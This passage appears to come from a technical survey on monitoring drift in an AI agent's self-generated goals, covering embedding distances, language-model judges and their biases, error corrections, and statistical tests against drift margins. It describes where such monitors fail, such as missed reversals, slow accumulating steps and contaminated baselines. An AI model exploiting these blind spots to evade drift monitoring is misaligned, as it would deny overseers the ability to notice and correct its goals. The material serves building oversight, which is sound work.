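The remedy is to save every goal as text and embed the whole log with one fixed model. If that model becomes unavailable, the whole log has to be embedded again with its replacement. The model's settings also have to stay fixed. *One Embedder, Any Task* (2022) introduces a model that takes an instruction along with each text and gives the same text different vectors for different instructions. Liu's earlier Reddit study combined DeBERTa's output one way for its main result and another way for a follow-up on long-standing users, so the two results were not on the same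 scale. Embedding the same few dozen sentences each time will reveal an accidental change, because their vectors should stay the same apart from rounding.

Even a frozen embedding model may be too similar to the goal generator to detect some of its drift. Suppose the generator is built on a Qwen3 language model and the embeddings come from Qwen3-Embedding-8B. If the whole family represents "tidy the counter" and "clear the counter" as nearly the same, the generator may switch freely between them with little measured drift, even though the agent might have stopped putting things away and started pushing them onto the floor. How often this happens is unknown. Measuring drift with a second model from another family is an easy precaution, and a large disagreement between the two models would show which goals to read.

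### Human and model writing over time

Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of a conclusion that depends on the representation in *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*. They collected academic abstracts, blog posts and news articles by 412 people, each of whom had written for at least five consecutive years. Language models wrote a counterpart to each document on the same topic and with the same target length. Cao and colleagues averaged the vectors of each year's documents and added up the distances between the averages for successive years. They then counted how often a person's writing had drifted further than a model's matching series.

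| Representation | Share of people who drifted further than the model |
|---|---|
| MiniLM sentence embeddings | 75% to 85%, depending on the language model |
| E5-Large sentence embeddings | About 68%, averaged over six language models |
| Word frequencies | 20% to 33%, depending on the language model |

People drifted further than models did under both sentence embeddings, but less consistently under E5-Large. A narrower cone of embeddings can't explain the smaller margin, because shrinking all distances equally wouldn't change whether the person or the model drifted further in any comparison. E5-Large must therefore order some of the pairs differently.

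When drift was measured with word frequencies, the result reversed, and the language models drifted further than people. Both results can be correct, because word frequencies measure wording, and the language models varied their words more while their meaning moved less. Changing the sentence-embedding model changed the size of the difference, but people's meaning still drifted further. The word-frequency result does contradict the broader claim that people's writing drifted further. If an agent's goals showed a large shift in word frequencies but little movement in sentence embeddings, that would suggest rewording, though it could also come from small edits that the embeddings miss.

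Each academic author's yearly average is based on only one abstract, so ordinary variety between abstracts counts as drift. If people's documents are more varied than a model's, people will appear to drift further even without a lasting change. This would affect both MiniLM and E5-Large, so their agreement doesn't rule it out.

Jo and Raghavan also found that word-based and embedding-based measures can give different results. On both kinds of measure, stories first drafted by an AI system were much more alike than people's final versions. After editing, the word-based differences between AI-assisted and unaided stories had almost vanished, while most of the embedding-based differences remained.

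### Validating the measurement on the agent's own goals

General benchmarks are a poor guide to how an embedding model will treat a particular agent's goals, so it needs testing on labelled pairs of those goals. The choice of pairs can decide the result. People tend to reverse an instruction by changing a word or two and to paraphrase it by changing most of the words. When Frias tested nine embedding set-ups on pairs like these, most of them rated every reversal as closer to the original than any paraphrase. A fairer test varies meaning and wording separately, as in this table for the goal "leave the oven on":

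| | Similar words | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal | "Keep the oven on" | "Don't switch off the cooker" |
| Reversed goal | "Leave the oven off" | "Make sure the cooker isn't running" |

With wording balanced in this way, Frias measured how often each set-up scored a text that kept the original meaning as closer to the original than a text that changed it. The results ranged from 44% to 82%, where guessing gives 50%. The two best set-ups reached 79% to 90% when distinguishing full reversals from paraphrases with a similar number of shared words. Some embedding models can detect reversals, then, but the one in the deployed guard could not. These results also help to explain why pass rates in *Sentence Smith* were much higher when the paraphrases shared most of their words with the originals. The software that Li and colleagues built for that study can generate the reversed versions,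 and running success tests on saved trajectories can confirm the labels.

Some of the pairs should come from checkpoints or prompts that were not used to choose the method. Frias fitted a rule that combined cosine similarity with word overlap. It scored 0.750 on one set of instructions but only 0.533, close to chance, on a set written separately.

Planted shifts test the whole measurement rather than single pairs. An evaluator takes two samples from the same checkpoint, replaces a known share of one with goals of another kind, and calculates the distance between the samples. For moves from cutting to tidying in the kitchen example, squared MMD with σ = 1 is 0.020 when 10% of all goals move, 0.079 when 20% move and 0.178 when 30% move. A measured value of 0.079 is therefore about as large as a planted 20% shift. The evaluator has to state the kind of shift, because a value of 0.071 could come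 from moving 30% of the goals to cooking or 19% to tidying. Planting reversals and changed quantities shows which kinds of drift the method would miss.

A control with no planted shift is just as important. When Liu and Shu simulated data with no change in length or content, their statistical test gave a significant result in 10% to 15% of runs instead of the intended 5%.

The next step is to repeat the measurement with several embedding models that differ in family, training data and size, chosen before anyone sees the results. Jo and Raghavan named seven in advance because there is no standard choice. AI-assisted writing was significantly more uniform than unaided writing in 19 of their 28 tests, so someone who chose a model afterwards might have reported only significant results or only null ones.

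Different embedding models give raw distances on different scales, so it helps to also report the rank order of the checkpoints. If three checkpoints have distances of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.31 under one model and 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08 under another, the third moved furthest under both. The ranking can also change with the embedding model, as the ordering of some diversity measures did in EmbDivBench. Because a ranking doesn't show whether the changes are trivial, each distance should appear beside the paraphrase baseline for the same model.

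### When all the embedding models agree

Embedding models may agree only because they share the same error. Many are trained on similar text and evaluated on a similarity scale that gives topic the most weight. All 13 models that Deng and colleagues tested scored close to chance on the study's original set of number questions. If an agent switched from cutting apples into two pieces to cutting them into eight, several models might all show no drift.

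*vMF Sentence LDA* (2026) tests a method for finding topics in text, using three embedding models. On news articles, the method had the highest topic coherence in 10, 9 and 7 of 12 conditions, respectively. The paper concludes that this result does not depend on any one of the three models, but limits that conclusion to the class of English sentence models it considered. Liu's original Reddit finding held up under several statistical designs, but they all used the same DeBERTa similarities, so their agreement was little evidence of whether the comments had become more alike.

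Planted shifts can fully answer this objection, while adding more embedding models can't, because the shifts' labels come from people or success tests rather than from embeddings. If every model detects a planted 10% shift from cutting to tidying, their agreement that no such shift occurred in the real run is good evidence. If they all miss a planted change from two pieces to eight, their agreement isn't evidence about quantities, and a program that extracts the numbers from the goals would measure quantities better.

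## Language models as judges of how goals have changed

A language-model judge can answer a direct question about two goals, such as whether a test for "cut the apple into two pieces" would also accept cutting it into eight. An embedding model turns the two goals into vectors, and someone has to interpret the distance between them. Designers can use judges to decide whether two goals are the same, to sort goals into fixed categories, or to describe how two samples of goals differ. Most evidence about how well judges perform comes from grading chatbot answers, so it applies only roughly to short goal descriptions.

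### Deciding whether two goals are the same

The judge's prompt has to state when two goals count as the same. Otherwise, the judge may treat "slice the potato" and "slice the apple" as the same goal in one call and as different goals in the next. A few labelled examples help, and so does an instruction for doubtful cases. *R-Diverse*, for example, tells the judge to answer "duplicate" when in doubt.

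To compare two checkpoints, an evaluator draws random pairs of earlier goals, pairs of later goals, and pairs with one of each. The evaluator removes anything that identifies the checkpoint, shuffles all the pairs together, and sends each pair to the judge in a separate call, with the two goals in random order. Some pairs should be sent in both orders. Whether two goals are the same doesn't depend on their order, so if the judge's answer changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong. Pairs used as examples in the prompt or to refine its wording should not appear in the measured sample.

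The shares of "same" answers for the three types of pair can replace α, β and γ in the formula for squared MMD. If a perfect judge matched the kitchen goals by kind, the shares for shift X would be 0.38, 0.44 and 0.32, and the result would be 0.38 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.18. Suppose the judge recognises only 90% of matching pairs and wrongly matches 5% of the others. Each share s then becomes 0.05 + 0.85s. The 0.05 cancels in the formula, and the result shrinks to 0.85 × 0.18 = 0.153. This cancellation fails if the judge makes more errors on one type of pair than on another.

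### Sorting goals into fixed categories

Sorting goals into categories takes only one call per goal. The designer reads goals from the whole run, writes a one-sentence definition of each category, adds "none of these", and freezes the list. The judge receives the goals in random order, without being told which checkpoint each came from. The order of the categories should also vary between calls, in case the judge tends to pick whichever comes first. If "none of these" becomes common, the designer needs to update the list and have the judge sort the goals from every checkpoint again.

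If the judge can't see which checkpoint each goal came from and the generator hasn't changed, the judge's answers are unrelated to the checkpoint labels. A permutation test on the category shares then keeps its intended false-alarm rate even when the judge is inaccurate. But a significant result can still come from rewording. If the agent starts writing longer goals and the judge tends to call long goals "cooking", the cooking share will rise even if the goals' subjects haven't changed. Having the judge sort a paraphrased copy of the reference set measures this effect.

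Raw agreement with human labels is a poor test of a judge, especially for rare categories. If 2% of goals are of a new kind, a judge that never reports that kind agrees with people 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

The judge that never reports the new kind has a kappa of zero. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on a standard set of chatbot comparisons. The judge with the highest kappa, 0.51, had 85% raw agreement, excluding ties.

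Human labels contain errors too. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two trained annotators agreed on only 66.5% of 400 comparisons of answer quality. People would probably agree more often about whether a goal involves cutting, but at least two people should still label the goals used to check a judge.

### Correcting a count for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge catches 90% of goals of a new kind and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The first rate is its sensitivity, q₁ = 0.90. Its specificity, the share of other goals that it correctly leaves alone, is q₀ = 0.95. If the true share of new goals is θ, the judge reports a share of

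p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

When 2% of the goals are truly new, this gives 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.067. The judge therefore reports 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the goals it flags are not new. Solving for θ recovers the true share:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.017/0.85 = 0.02.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in this way and calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judged sample and the calibration set. The calibration set is the human-labelled examples used to estimate q₀ and q₁.

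That uncertainty is large for rare kinds of goal. With 200 judged goals, the corrected 2% has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points even if the error rates are known exactly, so it can't be distinguished from zero. Judging thousands more goals helps, but estimating the false-alarm rate from 200 labelled ordinary goals still leaves a standard error of 1.8 points. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labelling would give about ten ordinary goals for every new one here.

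In this case, human labels alone would do better, because labelling 200 random goals by hand would give a standard error of about 1.0 point. Under Lee and colleagues' criterion, adding a judge with these error rates improves on the same number of human labels alone only when the new kind makes up between about 8% and 87% of all goals. None of the seven judges they tested on one set of chatbot comparisons met the criterion, though one did on an easier set. A judge is therefore better suited to tracking common kinds of goal than to estimating the share of a rare one.

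### Error rates that change between checkpoints

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the measured goals as on the calibration set. Training can break this assumption by changing how the agent writes. The table shows the effect of measuring the error rates at an early checkpoint and reusing them at later ones. The judge catches 90% of new goals throughout, and only its false-alarm rate changes.

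| Checkpoint | Truly new | Other goals wrongly flagged | Judge reports | After the old correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% | 5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Late, more false alarms | 2% | 8% | 9.6% | 5.5% |
| Late, fewer false alarms | 4% | 2% | 5.5% | 0.6% |

In the second row, the new kind seems to have become much more common, although its share hasn't changed. In the third, its share seems to have fallen, although it has doubled.

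*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. Judges graded answers to biology questions, on which Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge and the same error rates used for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, and the confidence interval excluded zero. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's value of J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Since J is the denominator of the correction, a low value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

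The remedy is to label some goals from every checkpoint in the comparison and report J for each checkpoint. In Fiedler's biology example, using separate error rates removed the confident wrong answer, but the new interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method, PPI++, takes the share that people found in a labelled sample from the model being measured, and adjusts it according to how the judge's results on the full sample differ from its results on the labelled one. PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overestimated its size, at 15 points.

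Similar J values at two checkpoints are not enough to justify using the same correction for both. On mathematics questions, the two models' J values did not differ significantly and their true accuracy was almost equal, but the shared correction produced a significant gap of 9 points between them.

### Proposing differences and checking them

Sorting goals into categories measures changes only in the categories someone thought to list. To find other changes, one could show a language model both samples and ask how they differ, but the answer may sound plausible but be true of only a few goals. In the propose-and-verify method, one model reads a few examples and suggests many possible differences, and another checks each one against a larger sample.

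Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) developed this method in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. They gave GPT-3 five texts from each of two groups and had it complete a sentence about how one group differed from the other. Repeating this with other texts produced 60 candidate descriptions. For each description, a verifier then chose the better-fitting text in 400 random pairs, each with one text from each group. It compared each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second text.

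The test used 54 datasets in which people had already described the difference between the groups. Without the verifier, the top five descriptions from a 13-billion-parameter proposer included a close match to the human description for 7% of the datasets. Adding the verifier raised this to 31%, training the proposer for the task raised it to 61%, and using a larger proposer raised it to 76%.

In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), Zhong, Zhang and colleagues describe D5, a follow-up system that lets the user state what kind of difference matters. They tested it on artificial collections of text with one relevant difference and a more obvious irrelevant one. With GPT-4 as the proposer, D5 found the relevant difference 27% of the time, compared with 15% without the stated aim and 8% without the verifier. For an agent's goals, the user could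 ask D5 to find changes in what the goals require and ignore changes in style.

On real texts, D5 produced 3,296 descriptions of differences. Human raters checked 21 of them on texts that the system had not used, and 13 held up after a correction for multiple tests. The success rate for the rest is probably lower, because the researchers picked those 21 partly because they were likely to pass.

The verifier also overestimated the size of the differences. It found that complaints about legroom were 38 percentage points more common in reviews of an Air Canada subsidiary than in reviews of the main airline, whereas human raters put the difference at 16 points. The verifier's estimate was also higher in the other four examples the paper discusses in detail. One likely reason is that the verifier used the half of the data that had suggested the differences, while the human raters used the other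 half.

For two checkpoints of a goal generator, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Split each checkpoint's goals into two random halves, keeping goals from the same episode together.
2. Show the proposer small batches from the first halves. Call the checkpoints A and B, and switch the letters at random between batches.
3. Rewrite each suggestion as a statement that is true or false of a single goal, such as "requires heating food", and merge duplicates.
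4. Have the verifier check each statement against one goal at a time from the second halves, without showing which checkpoint wrote it.
5. Compare the share of goals that fit each statement at the two checkpoints, using a significance threshold that allows for the number of statements.
6. Repeat everything with two samples from the same checkpoint. Any differences that survive are false discoveries.

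The fifth step can require a large change, because keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% across 60 statements means each one needs a p-value below about 0.0008. If the second halves hold 100 goals each, a kind of goal that starts at 20% of goals would have to reach about 42% to pass. To detect smaller changes, evaluators who have saved the checkpoints can generate more goals, and others can test fewer statements.

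### Finding candidates with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a few active features out of many thousands, each of which tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use these features in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* to propose differences between sets of text. They run every text through one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which features become active. This model only reads the texts, so it doesn't have to be the one that wrote them.

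They then subtract each feature's frequency in one set from its frequency in the other. For the 200 features with the largest differences, a language model writes new labels and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses. A judge checks each hypothesis on every text, and a hypothesis passes if the difference in frequency is more than 1 percentage point.

In tests with known differences, the top features scored 0.75 for film genres and 0.80 for changes of tone, where 1 means the same as the true difference and 0.5 means related to it. GPT-5, which compared the two sets directly, scored 0.90 and 0.78, so the features had no clear advantage in accuracy. They were more useful for comparing one chatbot with nine others. More of the hypotheses based on features passed the judge's check than those from methods that used only language models, and the differences were larger on average. Generating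 them took 3.5 million tokens, compared with at least 25 million for the other methods.

The largest differences that passed are convincing. For example, Grok-4's rate of asking users for more context was 46 percentage points higher than any other chatbot's. But a hypothesis about sarcastic agreement in Gemini 2.5 Pro passed with a difference of only 1.2 points. If two models each show a trait in 5% of responses, samples of 1,000 responses will often differ by a point through chance alone. The judge also checked the same responses that had suggested the hypotheses, so the smaller differences need confirmation on new text.

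Jiang and colleagues also compared five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, on 1,000 chat prompts, which closely resembles comparing checkpoints in fixed contexts. They searched for features that became steadily more common, and the judge confirmed several trends. Nuanced answers that mentioned trade-offs became more common with each generation, and personalised offers of further help began with GPT-4.1. It is unknown whether the method works as well on goals of a few words, since a short text gives the autoencoder less input.

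### Order, length, family and wording

A judge that favours one position can create apparent drift if the earlier goal always comes first. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's share of verdicts for the first answer was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose answers in one position about 69% of the time. Among models released in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.083. Repeating the same call doesn't expose this bias. Two of the judges were almost perfectly consistent across repeated calls but still had biases above 0.10.

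Weaker judges can be less consistent than random guessing. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, judges from four older families of open models reversed 55.4% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Randomizing the order cancels position bias on average. Many evaluators also query the judge in both orders and record a tie if the two verdicts disagree, but this discards some correct verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping positions lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons.

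**Length.** The evidence on whether length affects verdicts conflicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). That is surprisingly low, because people chose the longer answer in about 70% of the comparisons that *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) drew from the same source, and judges that mostly agree with people should show some correlation. When *Judging the Judges* tested padded answers, three judges preferred the longer version, a Claude model preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Evaluators should therefore test their own judge with padded goals, particularly if goals grow longer during training.

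A judge may favour text from models in its own family. Awuni and colleagues tested this by comparing how often a family's answers won under a judge from that family and under the other three judges. Every judge saw the same answers, so differences in answer quality didn't distort the result. Answers won 6.7 percentage points more often on average under the same-family judge, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it per token, and adjusting for predictability removed 61% of the effect.

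Other studies differ on which judges have this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant effect for three answer generators after controlling for question difficulty and answer quality.

A judge's preference for its own model family matters most when it rates the quality of goals, for example by deciding which are well posed. If the judge and the generator belong to the same family, the preference affects every checkpoint and may partly cancel out when checkpoints are compared. But if training makes the generator's wording less familiar to the judge, the preference could fade, and the goals would seem to be getting worse. As with embedding models, a second judge from another family is a useful check.

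**Prompt wording.** A judge can give different verdicts when the same question is worded differently. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges the same items under two equivalent instructions, and repeated each instruction to measure the judges' inconsistency when the wording stayed the same. The table shows how much more often verdicts changed after rewording than after repetition.

| Task | Extra disagreement from rewording |
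|---|---|
| Rating a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Reducing the five-point ratings to two categories removed 59% of the effect, which is a reason to ask yes-or-no questions about goals. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) also found that rewording changed the majority verdict on several of ten questions, even with 20 trials per prompt, and concluded that a judge is a combination of a model and a prompt. The model and prompt should therefore both stay fixed for the whole run.

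### Replacing the judge during a run

A commercial model used as a judge may become unavailable before training ends, and its replacement will have different error rates. Suppose 2% of an agent's goals are of a new kind throughout the run, and both judges catch 90% of them. The first judge wrongly flags 5% of the other goals, so the measured share is 0.018 + 0.049 = 6.7%. The replacement wrongly flags 10%, so the measured share is 0.018 + 0.098 = 11.6%. The measured share would jump at the next checkpoint, although the agent hadn't changed.

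Changing the judge model probably affects verdicts more than changing its prompt. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict on 92% of conversations after its prompt was modified, while different judges agreed with it on 77% to 90%. Disagreements matter less if they cancel out, but if one judge is consistently stricter, the totals will change.

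When a judge is replaced, the surest remedy is to run the new one on the whole saved log, as with a replaced embedding model. If that costs too much, both judges can sort the same random sample of old goals, which shows how much of the jump comes from the replacement. The new judge should also sort the human-labelled goals, so that its error rates can replace the old ones in the correction. A provider may update a model without changing its name, so the judge should re-sort a few hundred old goals with each new checkpoint to reveal any change. Downloading an open model largely avoids this problem.

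### Judges against distances

Judges can describe what changed, whereas distances only measure how much. A designer can more easily act on a report that the share of goals requiring heat rose from 30% to 60% than on a squared MMD of 0.071. A judge can also apply a criterion that embeddings don't reflect, such as the success-test rule, though someone still has to choose the criterion.

Distances take less compute than a judge, but the difference matters mainly when the judge has to compare pairs. Sorting 200 goals from each of 50 checkpoints takes 10,000 short calls, while judging every pair among the 400 goals from two checkpoints takes 79,800.

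Distances are also more repeatable than judges' verdicts, because a frozen embedding model gives the same vectors each time. Some judges are nearly as repeatable. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, judges' self-agreement on identical prompts ranged from 63% to 100%, and it was at least 99% in a third of the combinations of judge and task. Open-ended descriptions are less stable. When Jiang and colleagues planted unusual correlations in a set of 1,000 texts and shuffled the texts, a language model found the correlations in some orders and missed them in others.

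A permutation test works equally well on distances and on the answers of a judge that isn't told which checkpoint each goal came from, so formal testing is not a strong reason to prefer distances. More importantly, distances need no list of categories, so they can respond to a change nobody expected. But they can miss reversed goals and changed quantities, which a judge can look for if prompted to.

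It therefore makes sense to calculate a distance and have a judge sort a random sample of goals at every checkpoint. Using the judge only when the distance rises would miss changes that embeddings don't detect. If either measure shows a change, propose-and-verify can help describe it. When the two disagree, someone should read the goals.

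## Baselines and the limits of acceptable drift

A squared MMD of 0.071, or a judge's report that cooking goals have doubled, describes a difference between two samples of goals. Whether that difference matters depends on which sample is the reference and how much change the designer will accept.

### What each reference shows

| Reference | What a difference from it shows |
|---|---|
| A second sample from the same checkpoint | How much distance chance produces |
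| The previous checkpoint | How fast the goals are changing now |
| The first checkpoint | How far the goals have moved in total |
| A frozen copy of the generator, given the current contexts | How much of the change comes from training the generator |
| The same stage of runs with other random seeds | How much of the result is peculiar to one run |
| Goals that people wrote or approved | How far the goals are from what people want |

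A frozen copy of the first generator helps separate the effect of training from the effect of changing contexts. In the earlier example of changing contexts, the copy's share of cooking goals would rise from 50% to 74%. If 84% of the trained generator's goals in the same late contexts are about cooking, 24 percentage points of the increase come from the contexts and 10 from training.

The reference copy must stay frozen. *CompassPlay* includes runs in which only the solver's objective drives training. In its theorem-proving experiments, the proposer is a separate model with fixed weights, so it could serve as a frozen reference. But in its coding experiments, the proposer and solver share weights, so training the solver also changes the proposer.

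Repeating the training with other random seeds shows whether drift has a consistent direction. Suppose three runs start with the same mix of goals, and one ends up with mostly cooking goals, one with mostly tidying and one with mostly washing up. The training method reliably causes drift, but which goals take over depends on the seed. If all three end up with mostly cooking goals, something in the reward or the kitchen probably favours cooking.

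Goals that people write usually differ in style from a generator's goals, so the distance between them is above zero from the start. Having people approve or reject the generator's early goals gives a reference set with more similar wording. This also avoids the main weakness of using the first checkpoint as the reference, which is that it may already have faults. *SAHOO* acknowledges this weakness in its index, which measures divergence from the starting model and so can't reveal that the starting model was misaligned. In R-Zero's first round, nearly a quarter of the questions were invalid, so a later round could match it perfectly and still be poor training data.

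### Small steps that add up

Suppose the kitchen agent moves 3% of its goals from cutting to cooking between consecutive checkpoints. With 200 goals per checkpoint, squared MMD must exceed about 0.01 to be distinguishable from chance. The table gives the true distances, with σ = 1.

| Steps taken | Share of cutting goals | Squared MMD from previous checkpoint | Squared MMD from first checkpoint |
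|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.0007 | 0.011 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.0007 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.0007 | 0.071 |

Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one is unlikely to raise an alarm, even though the agent completes shift X in ten steps. Squared MMD exaggerates the difference between one step and the full shift, because ten equal steps in one direction multiply it by 100. The 1-Wasserstein distance rises only from 0.03 to 0.3, but its value for a single step is still far below the distance of about 0.12 between two samples of 200 goals from the same checkpoint.

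Web text has drifted in a similar way. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, embedded documents from three large collections of web pages and compared each year's average vector with the average for 2013. The distance grew almost steadily in every collection, under all three embedding models. Part of the change came from how the text was collected. In 2017, the archive behind all three collections widened its coverage. The number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two, and the mix of subjects changed more than in any other year. A change in how an agent logs its goals could produce a similar jump.

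*SAHOO* compares every revision with the starting model so that small changes can't accumulate unnoticed. The previous checkpoint is a useful second reference because it shows when a sudden change happened, such as after an adjustment to the reward.

### Repeated checks

A monitor that tests 100 checkpoints at the 5% level will raise five false alarms on average if the generator never changes. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99.4%. Tests that share a reference sample aren't independent, since an unusual reference sample makes every later checkpoint look different. The expected number of false alarms is still five, but they tend to cluster, which looks like lasting drift. Drawing a fresh reference sample from the saved checkpoint for each test removes this dependence.

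The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 tests, each needs a p-value below 0.0005. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles is too coarse for this, because a single shuffle that reaches the observed value gives 0.001. The correction also delays alarms for real drift. In the kitchen example, it raises the threshold for squared MMD from about 0.01 to about 0.03, so the gradual shift in the table would exceed it at the seventh step instead of the fourth.

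If nobody knows how long the run will last, the monitor can allow an error rate of 0.05/(k(k + 1)) at the kth test, which keeps the sum of these rates from exceeding 0.05. But the tenth test then needs a p-value below 0.00045 and the hundredth needs one below 0.000005, which makes late drift very hard to detect.

Sequential tests suit long runs better because they accumulate evidence from one check to the next. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) builds a monitor from confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value at once. Checking the results after every batch therefore doesn't raise the false-alarm rate. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a sequential test for changes in a language model's behaviour,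 with an adjustable tolerance for small ones. In case studies of toxicity and translation, the test detected changes using hundreds of prompts.

### Testing against a margin

An alarm can correctly detect drift that is too small to matter. The squared MMD produced by chance is inversely proportional to the sample size, so with 20,000 goals per checkpoint instead of 200, an ordinary test would detect a shift of about 1% of the goals from cutting to cooking. Conversely, Liu and Gandy (2026) point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that a test with too little data may find no difference simply because it lacks power, so a non-significant result isn't evidence that the goals have stayed the same.

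A designer can instead decide in advance how much drift is too much, and test against that margin.

| Test | Starting assumption | What a significant result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-sample test | The goal distributions are identical | Some drift |
| Closeness test | Drift is no larger than the margin | Drift larger than the margin |
| Equivalence test | Drift is at least as large as the margin | Drift smaller than the margin |

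An equivalence test requires evidence that drift is small before concluding that it is. If the true drift is near the margin or the samples are small, neither a closeness test nor an equivalence test is likely to give a significant result, and it remains unclear whether the drift is within the margin.

One of Liu and Gandy's equivalence tests uses the triangle inequality, by which the true MMD can't exceed the measured MMD plus the sampling error. The test estimates the sampling error by resampling the data, and supports equivalence only when the measured MMD plus this estimate is below the margin.

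Suppose the kitchen's designer will accept up to 15% of the goals moving from cutting to cooking, which corresponds to an unsquared MMD of 0.133. With 200 goals from each checkpoint, the allowance for sampling error is about 0.117, so the measured MMD would have to be below 0.016. Even an unchanged generator would pass only about 6% of the time. With 2,000 goals, the allowance shrinks to 0.037, and an unchanged generator would nearly always pass. Showing that drift is small can therefore take many more goals than showing that some drift exists. Liu and Gandy also describe a more powerful test based on a normal approximation, but it can indicate equivalence too often when the sample or the margin is small.

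Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) developed a closeness test in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* They explain that a permutation test can't set the closeness test's threshold because shuffling the labels assumes that the two samples are interchangeable, while a closeness test has to allow for a real difference up to the margin. The same problem affects equivalence tests.

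They also found that one pair of distributions can be easier to tell apart than another pair with the same MMD. In simulations with squared MMD fixed at 0.005 and 50 points per sample, pairs of more concentrated distributions tended to give lower p-values. To correct for this, when the kernel has a maximum of 1, they divide squared MMD by 4 − α − β, where α and β are the average similarities within each distribution. The adjusted values are 0.025 for shift X and 0.060 for shift Y, and their ratio barely changes. The adjustment matters more if a generator collapses, because the divisor then approaches 2 instead of 4.

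The margin still has to be chosen. Liu and Gandy propose using the smallest margin at which the test reaches a chosen power. This margin grows as the sample shrinks, so it reflects what the sample can establish rather than how much drift is acceptable. Zhou and colleagues take the margin from the distance between two distributions that someone already understands, then test whether a new pair is further apart. For an agent, the reference pair could be two earlier checkpoints whose goals people had read and judged equally good.

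### Giving a distance a scale

Many pairs of harmless samples give a better scale than one pair. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, monitored queries to a hosted language model for attempts to copy it by collecting its answers. They calculated squared MMD between many pairs of harmless batches and set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of those values. With 1,500 queries per batch, only 0.3% of new harmless batches raised an alarm.

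Detection depended on the attacker's share of the queries in a batch. The monitor caught 59% of batches when that share was 5%, 94% when it was 10%, and all of them when it was 25% or more. Batch size also mattered. In a smaller comparison with a 5% share, the monitor caught 74.4% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of batches of 100. A sample of 200 goals is much closer in size to the smaller batches.

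This calibration fails if the batches assumed to be harmless aren't. When attacker queries made up 5% of the reference pool, clean batches raised an alarm 62.7% of the time, while batches that also contained 5% attacker queries almost never did. If bad goals are already common in the approved checkpoints, a monitor will treat them as normal and may treat their disappearance as drift.

For a goal generator, the harmless batches should include the kinds of variation the designer considers harmless, such as goals from different episodes and reworded goals from the paraphrase baseline.

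Distances between familiar collections of text give a more intuitive scale for drift. Thomas and colleagues found that drift within a collection since 2013 could be as large as the distance between the 2013 portions of DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. The same drift was only half the distance between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, so the choice of pair changes how large the drift seems. A kitchen designer could measure the distance between kitchen goals and workshop goals, and report drift as a fraction of it. That would show whether the change was large, but not whether it was harmful.

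### SAHOO's Goal Drift Index

*SAHOO* combines several measurements into one index with a fixed threshold. It compares a model's original answer to a task with its latest revision:

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.12 × lexical + 0.21 × structural + 0.29 × distributional.

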